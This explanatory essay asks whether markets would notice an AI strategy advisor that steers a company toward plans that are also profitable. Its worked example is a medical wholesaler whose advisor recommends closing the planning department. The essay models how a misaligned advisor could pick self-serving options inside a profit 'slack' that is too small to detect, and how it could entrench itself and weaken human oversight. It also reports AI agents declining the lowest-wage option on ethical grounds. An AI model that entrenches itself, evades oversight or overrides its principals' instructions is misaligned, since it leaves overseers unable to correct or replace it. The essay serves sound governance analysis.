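# Can Markets Check an AI Advisor Whose Profitable Advice Serves Its Own Goals?

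## What does the claim say?

Executives and directors have begun to consult AI systems on strategy, such as which markets to enter, which businesses to buy and where to cut costs. An AI advisor is a system that gives such advice while people keep the formal decision. The claim is that an AI advisor with goals of its own could pursue them through advice that is also profitable, and that markets would not stop it. The reasoning is that investors notice when bad advice loses money, and markets punish the company for the loss, but markets do not punish a company for serving someone other than its shareholders.

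In a hypothetical case, the board of a medical supplies wholesaler wants higher margins. Its AI advisor recommends handing purchasing, pricing and stock planning to software built around the same AI system, and closing the department of 200 planners who do that work now. The directors read the plan, question the chief executive and approve it. Costs fall, profits rise by a tenth, and the share price rises too. Three years later, the planners are gone, nobody at the company can place a season's orders without the system, and switching to another supplier would mean months of disruption. The plan benefited shareholders, but it also led to entrenchment, meaning that the advisor became hard to replace. An investor cannot tell from the share price whether the advisor recommended the plan for the profit or for the entrenchment.

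The claim rests on four premises.

1. Markets respond to expected profit. Investors and lenders judge a company by what they think it will earn, and pay little attention to the motives behind its plans.
2. Some profitable strategies also serve the advisor.
3. The advisor can tell which strategies these are.
4. Nobody else checks whether a recommendation served the advisor.

If all four hold, an advisor with its own goals could pursue them through profitable recommendations without facing any market pressure. To predict that this will happen, one would also have to show that some advisor has such goals and acts on them.

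Expected profit includes profit in later years, so if investors foresee that the wholesaler's supplier will triple its fees once the planners have gone, the share price will fall today. The claim therefore needs plans that are still the best available after that cost, or plans whose shortfall is too small for outsiders to tell from ordinary misjudgement. The strategies usually said to serve an advisor are deeper dependence on AI, larger purchases of compute (the chips, data centres and cloud capacity on which AI systems run) and weaker human oversight. The claim also assumes that the advisor can identify such strategies, but a system could favour them without doing so if its training had left it biased towards plans that contain more AI. Its advice might look the same to the board even though it wasn't pursuing a goal.

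### How markets discipline a company

Market discipline is the pressure that outsiders with money at stake put on a company that performs badly. It works through several channels.

When a rival's product is better or cheaper, customers leave and revenue falls. They judge the product and rarely know anything about the strategy behind it.

Shareholders sell when they expect lower earnings. The lower share price hurts executives who hold shares, and it makes new capital dearer.

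Lenders charge more, or refuse to renew a loan, when they doubt the company can repay. Many loan contracts also let them step in once debts pass an agreed limit.

Activist investors buy a stake in a company that they think could earn more, then campaign for new directors or a new plan.

Takeover bidders buy the whole company when they believe that they could run it at a greater profit, and they often replace its management.

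All of these people act when they see or expect a shortfall, and the wholesaler shows none. An activist might still ask why the company depends so heavily on one supplier, but paying for a campaign over that question makes sense only if the answer is worth money.

Much of this pressure reaches executives through the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) used a mathematical model to study how that relationship changes when the chief executive has a private AI advisor that costs almost nothing to consult. In the model, she finds a possible deal and learns whether she can assess it herself. If she cannot, she may ask the directors, who can help but will take the request as a sign of low ability and become more likely to replace her. Shareholders choose a somewhat friendly board, one that sometimes keeps her even when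 a better candidate is available, because otherwise she would not ask.

An AI system that can solve some of these problems alone gives the executive less reason to ask the directors for advice. To keep her talking to them, shareholders have to make the board even friendlier, so monitoring weakens and dismissals become rarer. Giving the directors AI as well reduces this effect, but reverses it only if the technology helps them considerably more than it helps her. The AI in this model has no bias, so the result is not evidence that advisors serve themselves, and the model has not been tested against data. It does suggest that boards may watch executives less closely as executives rely more on AI.

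### What "misaligned" means, and who would gain

A misaligned AI system is one whose goals differ from those of the people it works for. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI risks that large companies disclose, uses a broader definition that covers AI systems that act in conflict with human goals or values, "especially the goals of designers or users", or with ethical standards. Neither definition requires malice or consciousness.

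*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Roberto Tallarita, who compares AI alignment to the central problem of corporate governance: investors can write some rules for managers, as programmers can for an AI system, but neither can write a rule for every situation. In what economists call a principal-agent problem, an agent acts for a principal whose interests or preferences differ from its own. Companies usually address this partly by paying managers in shares. Joshua Foster, an economist at Ivey Business School, notes that this remedy isn't available for AI: "You can't pay the model to care."

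The claim is not about the kind of misalignment shown in Foster's own experiments. He and Shannon Rawski told AI agents to maximise shareholder profit and had them choose among several wage levels, all of which the employees would accept. The lowest wage was the most profitable, but the agents declined to choose it and gave ethical reasons. Their values differed from the firm's instructions, but they gained nothing from the choice. It also cost the firm money, and market discipline can in principle detect that kind of departure.

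*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a system gives profit too much weight. It tested language models that were instructed to maximise profitability. The models accepted experts' reassurances that they would otherwise have questioned, rated dangers as less severe and held back advice to escalate a problem, though the size of the effect varied greatly between providers. The claim about markets instead concerns a system whose advice serves both profit and its own goals.

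That something else could be the interest of three different parties, and the wholesaler's plan would benefit any of them.

The AI system itself might gain by keeping its position and acquiring wider permissions. But "itself" is ambiguous. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that copies of the same model might have very different goals if their initial prompts differ. The copy that advises the board may not share the goals of the copy that runs the warehouse, although they could make a deal where their goals overlap.

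Later models of the same line might gain instead. The wholesaler will probably replace its advisor with a newer version within a year or two, and that version will benefit from the dependence the older one created. This could motivate the advice only if the advisor placed some value on its successors' position. Assuming that is a stronger claim than assuming it has an interest in staying switched on.

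The advice may also serve the developer, which collects the fees. This is an ordinary commercial conflict of interest, like that of a consultancy whose report recommends more consulting, and it can exist even if the AI has no goals of its own. The developer may have trained the AI to serve the developer's interests, or simply instructed it to. *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023) includes a small example. An AI sales agent was given a description of corporate values attributed to the oil company Shell, and a customer asked it for an electric car. The search returned a Tesla, which suited the customer, and a petrol-driven Porsche, which suited the corporate values. The experimenters created this conflict, so it existed regardless of which car the agent chose.

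Proof that an AI advisor's recommendations favour its maker would be good grounds for complaint against the maker, but it would not show whether the advisor has any goals of its own.

One might reply that companies have always employed people who do not share their goals. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of stock clerks, who do good work for fair wages and have too little authority to redirect the company to their own ends. An AI advisor has even less formal authority, since it decides nothing. But its advice concerns the direction of the whole company, so the comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the people who decide use their own judgement.

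### How far executives take strategic advice from AI

The most carefully collected figures come from surveys run by central banks and a university. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on surveys of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The American and British panels recruit their members by telephone, confirm their positions and do not pay them. These precautions matter because impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of such groups.

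The survey asked executives about their own use of AI technologies in a typical working week: 28% answered "not at all", 41% "up to 1 hour a week", 24% "1 to 5 hours a week" and 7% "more than 5 hours a week". Yotzov and colleagues convert these answers into an average of about 1.5 hours a week. In the United Kingdom, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

These hours include every kind of use, even tidying an email. An hour and a half is enough time to ask an AI system one very large question, so the figure cannot rule out influence on strategy. The firms also have a median of about 250 employees, according to Bank of England slides, and few firms of that size have traded shares for investors to sell or activists to buy.

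Surveys that ask directly about strategy come mainly from companies that sell AI products or services. IBM (2026), a vendor of AI software and consulting, worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to survey 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders in 33 geographies between February and April 2026. It reported that 64% were "comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input". A summary line at the top of the same announcement describes them as comfortable using AI "to help inform" such decisions, which is a much weaker claim. Both statements describe an attitude, and executives can be comfortable with something they have never done. The respondents also estimated that AI already makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention, but the typical examples in Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026)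 are price updates, stock allocation and the rerouting of shipments, which are routine tasks rather than strategic choices.

Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) is more directly relevant, though Capgemini is a consultancy that sells AI services and its sample is small. In August and September 2025, it asked 500 top executives, 100 of them chief executives, whether they use AI tools in their own role "to support or inform" strategic decisions at the top of the company. Of these, 17% said they did so actively, meaning as standard practice at several stages of a decision, 42% did so selectively, and another 31% were experimenting. Asked about AI's main role in their decisions, 29% named extending or challenging their strategic thinking. Most of the rest used it for research and office work.

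The executives expected active use to reach 38% within one to three years. Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) reports that nearly half of chief executives predicted in 2024 that advanced AI would mainly be driving growth by 2026. Now 10% say it is, although IBM changed its definition of "advanced" in between.

Results from smaller polls vary widely. Ivey Business School cites a November 2025 Gartner survey of 250 executives in which 17% said their organisations use AI tools to assist with decisions. *The AI influence* (Milburn, 2026) reports that Confluent, a software vendor, surveyed 200 British executives and 62% said they relied on AI for most of their business decisions. Differences in wording and in the choice of respondents probably explain much of that gap. In April 2026, Ferreira and Li judged that companies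 still rarely use AI agents to analyse complex business decisions independently.

A few investors include AI systems in their board or investment committee meetings. According to the Capgemini Research Institute, the boards of the Abu Dhabi holding company IHC and the investment company MGX each have an AI observer, and the investment committee of the American firm General Atlantic includes a non-voting AI system that agrees with its human members 80 to 90% of the time. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed a system named SKAI as a voting director in October 2025. Because it has a vote, SKAI is more than an advisor in the sense used above.

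### Whether anyone checks

Few companies seem to check whether an AI advisor's advice serves its own goals, though the evidence so far is indirect. Saeri and colleagues read 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest, 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI systems and two acknowledged misalignment. Both were among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in that group. A company may manage a risk that it never mentions in public, so these counts are weak evidence of what companies do internally. Of the same 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks.

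Capgemini's survey also asked executives what they do when an AI system contradicts their judgement. Most (56%) go back to the AI, either to reason through the question with it or to have it rerun the analysis. Another 27% take the matter to their team, 16% override the AI, and 1% follow its recommendation. Going back to the AI is sensible if executives are worried about a mistake in the analysis, but if they are worried about whose interest the recommendation serves, they are relying on the system they suspect.

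Boards might supply the missing scrutiny, but in a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 directors by the consultancy BCG (2026), nearly 40% of the chief executives said that their boards lack an informed view of how AI is reshaping growth strategy. Chief executives have their own reasons to think poorly of the people who supervise them, so the directors' answers are stronger evidence. Directors with less confidence in their knowledge of AI were more likely to think that their companies were moving too slowly on it. A board that thinks this way is unlikely to ask hard questions about a plan that brings in more AI.

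There are no known cases of an AI system pursuing its own goals through a company's strategy, only scenarios. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes institutions, including company boards, that hand over more and more decisions to AI because each step looks cheaper or more effective than keeping people in charge, until nobody can oversee the result. The paper offers this as an illustration and makes no claim about how likely it is. The lack of cases is weak evidence against the claim, because few companies have followed AI advice on strategy for long and such a case would look like a success from outside. For the same reasons, it is not evidence for the claim, so the four premises rest on argument and on experiments with present systems.

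## Why would a market overlook whose ends a profitable strategy serves?

### Selection by profit

An old argument in economics supports the first premise, that markets select for profit regardless of motive. Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) compares competition between companies to natural selection. Profitable companies survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever reasoning led to their decisions. In Alchian's example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still travelling are on that road. An observer might call them far-sighted, although they were merely lucky. The argument works equally well if a company's profits come from an advisor pursuing a private purpose instead of from luck.

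Alchian argued that a company need not earn the largest possible profit to survive. It only has to do better than its actual rivals, which it can do "even if all the competitors loaf". Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953, that natural selection helps to justify treating companies as profit maximisers (quoted in *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley's 2007 survey of later research). If Friedman was right, any recommendation that reduces profit, however slightly, eventually drives the company that follows it out of business, so an advisor can safely serve its own goals only when the plan it prefers is also the most profitable one. If Alchian was right, the advisor can sometimes promote a less profitable plan, as long as the company still does better than its rivals.

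Later theory mostly supports Alchian. In Nelson and Winter's model, companies grow by reinvesting their earnings and profit maximisers come to dominate, but prices are fixed and all companies have the same technology. Dutta and Radner let profits vary at random and found that the companies most likely to survive are not the ones that maximise expected profit. A company that maximises expected profit for its owners pays out everything above a certain reserve, and a run of losses eventually exhausts that reserve. Blume and Easley had already shown that inefficient companies can drive out efficient ones when prices depend on which companies hold the capital.

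Their survey also describes conditions under which selection would be immediate. If investors can trade on every possible outcome and have correct expectations, they never fund a company that falls short of maximum profit. The wholesaler's investors would meet that standard only if they knew about the better plan that the board never adopted.

### A small model

Two quantities are enough to describe the advisor's room for manoeuvre. Let s stand for any strategy open to the company. Its profit, p(s), is the annual return that shareholders can expect after all foreseeable costs, including the later cost of depending on one supplier. Its value to the advisor, b(s), is the extent to which it advances the advisor's own goals. Let p* be the profit of the best available strategy, and d the slack, meaning the shortfall in profit that outsiders cannot tell apart from chance or ordinary misjudgement.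 A misaligned advisor that avoids notice then follows this rule:

Choose the s with the highest b(s), among all s for which p(s) ≥ p* − d.

An honest advisor picks the highest p(s) and ignores b(s). Suppose that the wholesaler's board has four options, with invented figures:

| Option | Expected annual return, p(s) | Value to the advisor, b(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the planners and bargain harder with manufacturers | 9.0% | 0 |
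| Automate with another supplier's software | 10.1% | 2 |
| Automate with the advisor's own system | 10.0% | 8 |
| Automate with the advisor's own system and build a data centre for it | 7.0% | 10 |

Only the order of the numbers in the last column matters. With a slack of 0.2 percentage points, both plain automation plans qualify, and the advisor recommends the one that uses its own system. Shareholders lose 0.1 percentage points a year. The two plans are nearly tied on profit, so the advisor's interest decides between them.

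Now suppose the advisor's own system would return 10.3% instead. A disinterested advisor of equal skill would recommend it too, so this is a case of overlap. The self-serving advice costs shareholders nothing, and by the usual definition it isn't biased.

The data centre is an example of costly bias. It has the highest value to the advisor, but it costs shareholders 3.1 points a year, far more than the slack. The advisor in the model never recommends it, because the rule forbids it. A real advisor might recommend it if it overestimated the profit or valued the data centre more than going unnoticed. The company would then face the lenders, activists and bidders who respond to poor results.

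A weaker version of the claim says only that markets do not punish a company for serving a second party along with its shareholders. Defending it requires assuming only that the two parties' interests overlap. But when both sets of interests favor the same decision, the advisor's goals do not affect that decision, and an honest advisor would have left the wholesaler just as dependent. Any danger comes from what a misaligned advisor later does with a position that an honest one would also have acquired.

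The claim that a misaligned advisor can steer companies requires enough near-ties in profit between options that differ a good deal in b(s). It is much harder to defend the claim that the advisor could go on spending a large part of the profits on its own ends, because that requires costly bias to go unpunished for years.

Near-ties may well be common, because when the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible results, and the ranges of different actions overlap. Alchian took this point from the economist Gerhard Tintner. One plan may have both a higher average return and a greater chance of a large loss than another. Nobody can say which of the two "maximises profit" until they have decided how much risk to accept. An advisor could therefore defend a growth plan in March and a cautious one in September, choosing the argument that suits it each time, without saying anything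 false.

The model also assumes that the advisor cares about what happens after the conversation ends. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) assume the opposite in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*. Their AI consultant's preferences may differ from the user's, but they depend only on the conversation and the facts of the case, since a deployed system typically sees little else. A human consultant may want a project to succeed because success looks good on a CV, a stake that their AI consultant lacks.

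An advisor that values nothing beyond the conversation can still give bad advice. If its training rewarded answers that seemed helpful at the time, it may dwell on an option's surprising features, and Immorlica and colleagues construct an example in which a rational user gains nothing from entirely accurate advice. For such a system, b(s) would measure how well a recommendation is received in the meeting. The system would favour plans that entrench it only if those plans happened to sound convincing. The claim about a misaligned advisor therefore requires the considerably stronger assumption that the system values results beyond the conversation.

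### How large is the slack?

Company returns vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to strategy, and a small shortfall is hard to see among them. For illustration, suppose that a company's annual returns have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and that its advisor's bias lowers the average by d points. Over n years, the average return has a standard error of 30/√n. The shortfall becomes statistically significant at the 5% level when it reaches 1.96 times that error, which gives

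n = (1.96 × 30 / d)².

Detecting a shortfall of 0.2 points takes about 86,000 firm-years of data, and a shortfall of 2 points takes about 860. Even a shortfall of 10 points takes 35. An analyst who follows 100 companies for a decade has 1,000 firm-years.

The formula understates how much data the analyst would need in practice. With that many firm-years, a real shortfall has only an even chance of reaching significance, and raising the chance to 80% takes about twice as many firm-years. The formula also assumes the analyst knows what the companies would have earned with honest advice.

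It is too pessimistic in other ways. Analysts can subtract industry-wide movements. If that reduces the standard deviation to 10 points, the data needed falls by a factor of nine, to about 9,600 firm-years for a shortfall of 0.2 points and 96 for 2 points. A widely used advisor also leaves more data. With 1,000 client companies, a shortfall of 2 points could be detectable within a year even at the original standard deviation, if someone had a list of the clients and their results did not all move together. A shortfall of 0.2 points would still take 86 years to detect.

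Investors judge a plan when the company announces it, before they see results. If a plan costs shareholders 0.2% of the company's value every year, permanently, and investors discount future losses at 8% a year, the share price should fall by 2.5% at once. A share with the volatility assumed here moves by about 1.9% on an ordinary day, so few people would remark on the fall. The price would fall only if investors realised that the board had passed over a better plan. A permanent cost of 2% a year would cut the price by a quarter, and shareholders would certainly ask why.

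Statistics are also unnecessary when the waste is obvious. A finance director can spot an overpriced cloud contract in an afternoon by comparing two quotations. The calculation covers only what can be learned from returns, and accounts or contracts may show more.

The slack also limits the total cost of an advisor's self-serving choices. Ten near-ties that cost 0.2 points each add up to 2 points, which cuts the firm-years needed for detection from 86,000 to 860. If an advisor took every small opportunity, its bias would soon become costly, so it would have to limit its self-serving choices to the decisions that mattered most to it.

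A long record of success offers little reassurance, because it can come from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Some companies may have prospered for decades through similar luck, and a few years of good results cannot establish that their advice was the best available.

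### Human advisers who earn commissions

Human financial advisers to households offer a comparison, since many earn more when their clients buy certain products. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to advisers with different investment portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that benefited the advisers financially, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Others ran against the advisers' interests because they held company stock or consisted of index funds with very low fees.

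The advisers failed to correct the clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. That last result is the strongest evidence of bias, because such a portfolio needed little correction. The auditors could recognise the bias because they knew roughly what good advice would have been. Boards seldom know that about a strategy, which is also the main difficulty in testing an AI advisor.

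ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief by a behavioural research organisation that worked with the same three researchers, gives a sense of the scale. It cites academic research that puts the cost of conflicts of interest in American investment advice at $17 billion a year, with individual returns averaging 1% lower. Savers would have trouble noticing a loss of that size. If a client's portfolio typically strays 5 points a year from a comparable index fund, the slack formula gives 96 years before a shortfall of one point becomes significant, which is longer than anyone saves for retirement.

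Competition among financial advisers has not removed the problem. *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024) reports that the United States had more than 600,000 registered representatives of financial firms in 2022. The paper's explanation is that clients who cannot tell good advice from bad do not reward the better advisers, and that results take years to appear. Clients may also believe that advice is free when the fee is hidden, so an adviser who would rather disclose the fee may have to hide it too.

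Reuter and Schoar warn against attributing every poor portfolio to a conflict of interest. Advisers may hold mistaken beliefs about investing, have little time for each client or lack access to good products. Clients may also be better off with conflicted advice than with none, if they would have invested badly on their own. A board could likewise be better off with a biased AI advisor than with the directors' judgement alone.

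Directors know more about business than most savers know about funds, and they can pay for a second opinion. The household studies are therefore better evidence that biased advice can survive competition than that it would mislead boards.

Steering is also harder to detect in an AI than in a human adviser, whose private gain usually comes out of the client's money. The fund company pays the commission and recovers it through the fees it charges. In the model, a higher b(s) brings a lower p(s), so steering causes a loss that a patient auditor can measure.

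An AI advisor can gain from its advice at no cost to the client. When the wholesaler closes its planning department, the advisor becomes harder to replace, but the wholesaler pays nothing for that. It paid for software it wanted anyway. Any later cost of dependence, unlike a commission, has no fixed relation to the advisor's gain.

Whose goals the advice serves also affects which remedies work. In some theoretical work that Reuter and Schoar review, wary clients pay a high fee in advance so that the adviser has less reason to steer them. Similarly, a company can pay a flat subscription for its AI advisor to weaken the developer's interest in using the advice to sell more of its products. The subscription would not address a goal of the system's own that had no connection with payment. The case is much closer to that of an adviser paid by commission if the advice serves the developer by increasing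 its sales.

### When would rivals without the bias win?

One might object that small costs compound, so rivals with honest advice eventually take the market. Suppose two wholesalers start at the same size and reinvest all their earnings. One earns 8% a year, and the other earns 8% minus the cost of its advisor's bias.

| Annual cost of the bias | How much smaller after 10 years | Years until half the rival's size |
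|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1.8% | 374 |
| 2 points | 17% | 37 |
| 5 points | 38% | 15 |

Few strategies, and no current AI system, will last 374 years. A 2-point bias does serious damage within a decade, but the damage can still be mistaken for bad luck. With the 30-point standard deviation used above, a single company's bias would have to cost about 19 points a year to be clearly distinguishable from bad luck after ten years. For the ten-year average of 100 companies with the same bias, the threshold is 1.9 points. It falls to about 0.6 points if comparison with the industry reduces the standard deviation to 10. On these assumptions, competition would reliably select against biases of a point or two across an industry, but would act very slowly on a bias of 0.2 points.

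When margins are thin, a smaller bias is enough to ruin a company. Stephen Enke, whom Blume and Easley also quote, argued in 1951 that where companies compete actively, only those that come close to the best possible result earn enough to survive. If the wholesaler's best plan returns 0.5 points more than its investors require, a bias that lowers the return by 0.6 points will ruin it in the end, even if nobody ever identifies the cause. A company with a valuable patent could survive indefinitely with a much larger bias. The claim that markets overlook whose ends a profitable strategy serves is therefore weakest in crowded industries with standard products.

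Competition can check a biased AI advisor only if some rivals get better advice. Suppose an advisor's skill adds 3 points to a wholesaler's return and its bias takes away 0.5. The wholesaler is still 2.5 points ahead of a competitor that relies on human planners. It falls behind only if a competitor has an advisor that is just as skilled and less biased, and there may be no such competitor if every good advisor has the same bias.

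Evidence from human executives suggests that market discipline does restrain costly preferences. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied laws that made hostile takeovers harder. American states passed most of these laws in the second half of the 1980s, and each law protected companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their plants were. The researchers could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both plants faced the same local economy, but after the law only the Delaware company's managers had less to fear from a takeover.

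In the protected plants, production workers' wages rose by about 1% and white-collar wages by about 4%. Companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Productivity declined, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1%. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers under less pressure may prefer to avoid difficult decisions rather than build empires.

So the threat of takeover had been restraining those preferences, and it would presumably also restrain an AI advisor whose recommendations cost as much. The researchers could measure the effect because the preferences were expensive. If the managers had wanted something that cost shareholders nothing, neither profits nor productivity would have changed, and the threat of takeover would have given them no reason to drop it.

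Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would make matters worse. In his scenario, companies that hesitate to delegate to effective AI systems lose to those that don't, and people stop checking the systems' work after months without a mistake. He also expects selfish systems to outperform scrupulous ones, because a system willing to break rules when nobody is looking has more options. This goes further than the claim about advisors, which requires only that self-serving advice cost little, not that it be an advantage. Hendrycks presents the scenario as hypothetical, and it depends on buyers being unable to recognise a selfish system or unwilling to reject it.

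The part about delegation is easier to accept because it follows from the figures above. If the advisor adds 3 points and its bias costs 0.5, wholesalers that refuse it on principle will shrink relative to those that use it, and others will imitate the successful ones. Alchian observed that companies facing uncertainty copy whatever successful companies have in common, often without knowing which features produced the success. A competitor that copied the wholesaler's plan would probably close its own planning department too, whether or not closing it had raised the wholesaler's profits.

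## Which profitable moves would also serve the advisor?

Deeper dependence on AI, more compute and weaker oversight each have an ordinary business case, so an honest advisor would sometimes recommend them too. Past some point, going further with any of them no longer helps the company but still helps an advisor pursuing its own goals.

### Deeper dependence

Human managers can also make themselves hard to replace. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) argued that managers do this by spending the company's money on things they can run better than anyone else. One of their examples is a secretary who keeps the files in a way nobody else can follow. Another is the head of a railway who spends spare cash on upgrading it when shareholders would do better with a dividend. The larger the railway, the more the company loses by replacing the person who runs it best.

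Their model has four steps.

1. The manager invests an amount I in a line of business that suits her. With her in charge, the company is worth aG(I) − kI before her pay. Here a is her ability, k is the cost of each unit invested, and G(I) is the gross profit per unit of ability, which grows more and more slowly as I increases.
2. Nobody can undo the investment. A successor with a lower ability, r, would inherit it, and the company would then be worth rG(I) − kI.
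3. Only now does the manager negotiate her pay. The money has gone, so the directors simply compare what the company would earn under her with what it would earn under a successor. The gap is (a − r)G(I), and she can claim part of it.
4. The gap grows with I, so she has a reason to go on investing after the last unit has stopped paying for itself.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose that a is 10, r is 8, k is 1 and G(I) is 2√I, with money in millions of dollars. The company's value peaks at 100 when she invests 100, and the gap is then 40. If she owns a tenth of the shares and her pay is a tenth of the gap, she does best for herself by investing about 139, which lowers the company's value to about 97 and widens the gap to 47. Her pay rises by $0.7 million, and the company loses $3.2 million. Shleifer and Vishny also argue, without numbers, that pursuing a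 fairly small reward can be very wasteful.

In this model, only the manager's own shares give her a reason to limit the investment. An AI advisor owns no shares, and the equations set no limit on the investment for a manager without them. In practice, Shleifer and Vishny expect the board or a hostile bidder to step in once profits fall too low, so the limit on an AI advisor would be how far profits could fall before that happened.

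The comparison between a manager and an AI advisor is imperfect in two ways. The manager spends the money herself, while the advisor can only recommend spending it. The manager's reward is also mostly pay, which an AI system doesn't receive. But Shleifer and Vishny also count greater freedom over strategy as a reward, and an AI system could receive that. Its developer could collect the rest in fees.

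An investment protects a manager only if her successor cannot easily reverse it. Hiring staff gives her little protection, because a successor can dismiss them, whereas a specialised factory that would sell at a heavy loss gives her a lot. In the wholesaler's plan, the new software is easier to reverse than the closure of the planning department. The company could cancel the software subscription, but a new supplier could not bring back the 200 people who knew which hospitals order late and which manufacturers miss their delivery dates.

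Managers also have a reason to prefer agreements based on personal trust to written ones, because the company loses that trust when they leave. Shleifer and Vishny mention that Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films for Warner if his friend Steve Ross, the chief executive, left. The wholesaler has a similar problem if its ordering rules exist only in the AI system's stored instructions and past decisions.

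The theory predicts that companies will often lose market value when they buy other businesses and almost always gain when they sell them, and Shleifer and Vishny cite studies of bad acquisitions to support it. They concede that it would be extremely hard to rule out a simpler explanation, that managers just like running the businesses they buy. They also think most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably the most valuable ones available, even though they entrench her. If the same held for an AI advisor, advice that served its own goals would usually also be the most valuable advice available.

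### A margin of 23

Suppose the wholesaler's board has two plans in front of it. The figures are the company's total value in millions of dollars.

| Plan | With the present advisor | With a replacement | Loss from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 103 | 80 | 23 |

Shareholders prefer B because it is worth 3 more, and on these figures an honest advisor would recommend it. But once the company adopts B, it will keep its present advisor until the advisor costs it more than 23, which could happen through higher fees, poorer work or recommendations that serve somebody else. Under A, the company could switch advisors as soon as any of these problems appeared.

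One reply is that far-sighted investors would anticipate this. B is worth 103 only if nobody uses the margin against the company. If investors expect to lose an amount x this way, they should value B at 103 − x and prefer it to A only if x is less than 3. If they expect the supplier to take half the margin, they should value B at 91.5, and the share price should fall on the day the board announces B. If they expect to lose either all of the margin or none of it, they should prefer B only if the chance of losing it all is below 3/23, or about 13%.

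The reply is correct but incomplete. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that a board may sometimes block an investment that is worth more before subtracting the manager's pay, because the manager cannot commit not to exploit her position afterwards. But to apply the discount, investors would need to know three things.

The first is the 80, the company's value under B with a different advisor. Directors can estimate this by asking another supplier to quote for taking over the work. Shleifer and Vishny think a board can often tell that an investment has made the company more dependent on its manager, even when it cannot tell whether the investment was good. Investors outside the company have much less information.

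They would also need to know how much of the margin somebody will take, which depends partly on the contract. If the developer has agreed to fixed fees for ten years, it can't take much by raising its price, though it could still let the service get worse. Finally, they would need to know about plan A, which the company turned down, and companies rarely publish the plans they reject.

Even investors who knew all this would mark the share price down only by what they expected to lose. If the advisor uses its position merely to stay in place, x is zero and B really is worth 103, so they would apply no discount. Investors' foresight therefore works well against a supplier that plans to triple its fees, but poorly against an advisor that wants to keep its position and can do so without costing shareholders anything.

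The developer's next model could probably take over the wholesaler's ordering with little trouble, and the 80 would then apply only to a rival's system. If so, the developer holds the whole margin of 23, but the system that gave the advice is as easy to replace as before. Dependence therefore serves the developer more reliably than it serves the present system.

Profit and the advisor's interest diverge once the company considers what replacing the advisor would cost. Suppose plan C is the same as B, except that the wholesaler keeps 20 of its planners and a written set of ordering rules. C is worth 102 with the present advisor and 97 with a replacement. Its forecast is slightly lower than B's, but the most that anyone could extract is the margin of 5 between those two values. If investors expect to lose the same share of the margin under either plan, C is better for them when that share exceeds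 one eighteenth. A disinterested advisor would present C to the board. An advisor that wanted to stay would prefer B, and could truthfully point out that B has the higher forecast.

### Dependence that grows without a plan

A company can also become dependent without choosing between a plan A and a plan B. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, describe how this could happen to central banks and financial supervisors. AI first earns trust by doing simple, repetitive tasks well and cheaply, so senior officials give it harder ones, until the authority can no longer do its job without the system. Switching it off may then be impossible, because nobody else can take over its functions in time. They write, "In a sense, AI optimises to become irreplaceable." The qualifier "in a sense" matters because good work and low costs are enough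 to produce this result, whether or not the system wants it.

Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that confining AI to advice helps much. If officials rely on a system for analysis they cannot do themselves, they may have no real alternative to accepting its recommendations, and the advisor in effect becomes the decision-maker. This argument is directly relevant to companies where people keep the formal decision, but it is about public authorities, and Danielsson and Uthemann offer no data on how often this happens. A company can at least compare its results with those of competitors, which a central bank cannot easily do.

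Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect something similar across whole economies, with people losing the skills they would need to take back control and switching the systems off becoming steadily more disruptive. If they are right, the value of plan B with a replacement falls over time. It might be 95 in the first year, while former planners can still be reached, and 80 by the third. A board that measured its dependence only when it approved the plan would underestimate how dependent it would become.

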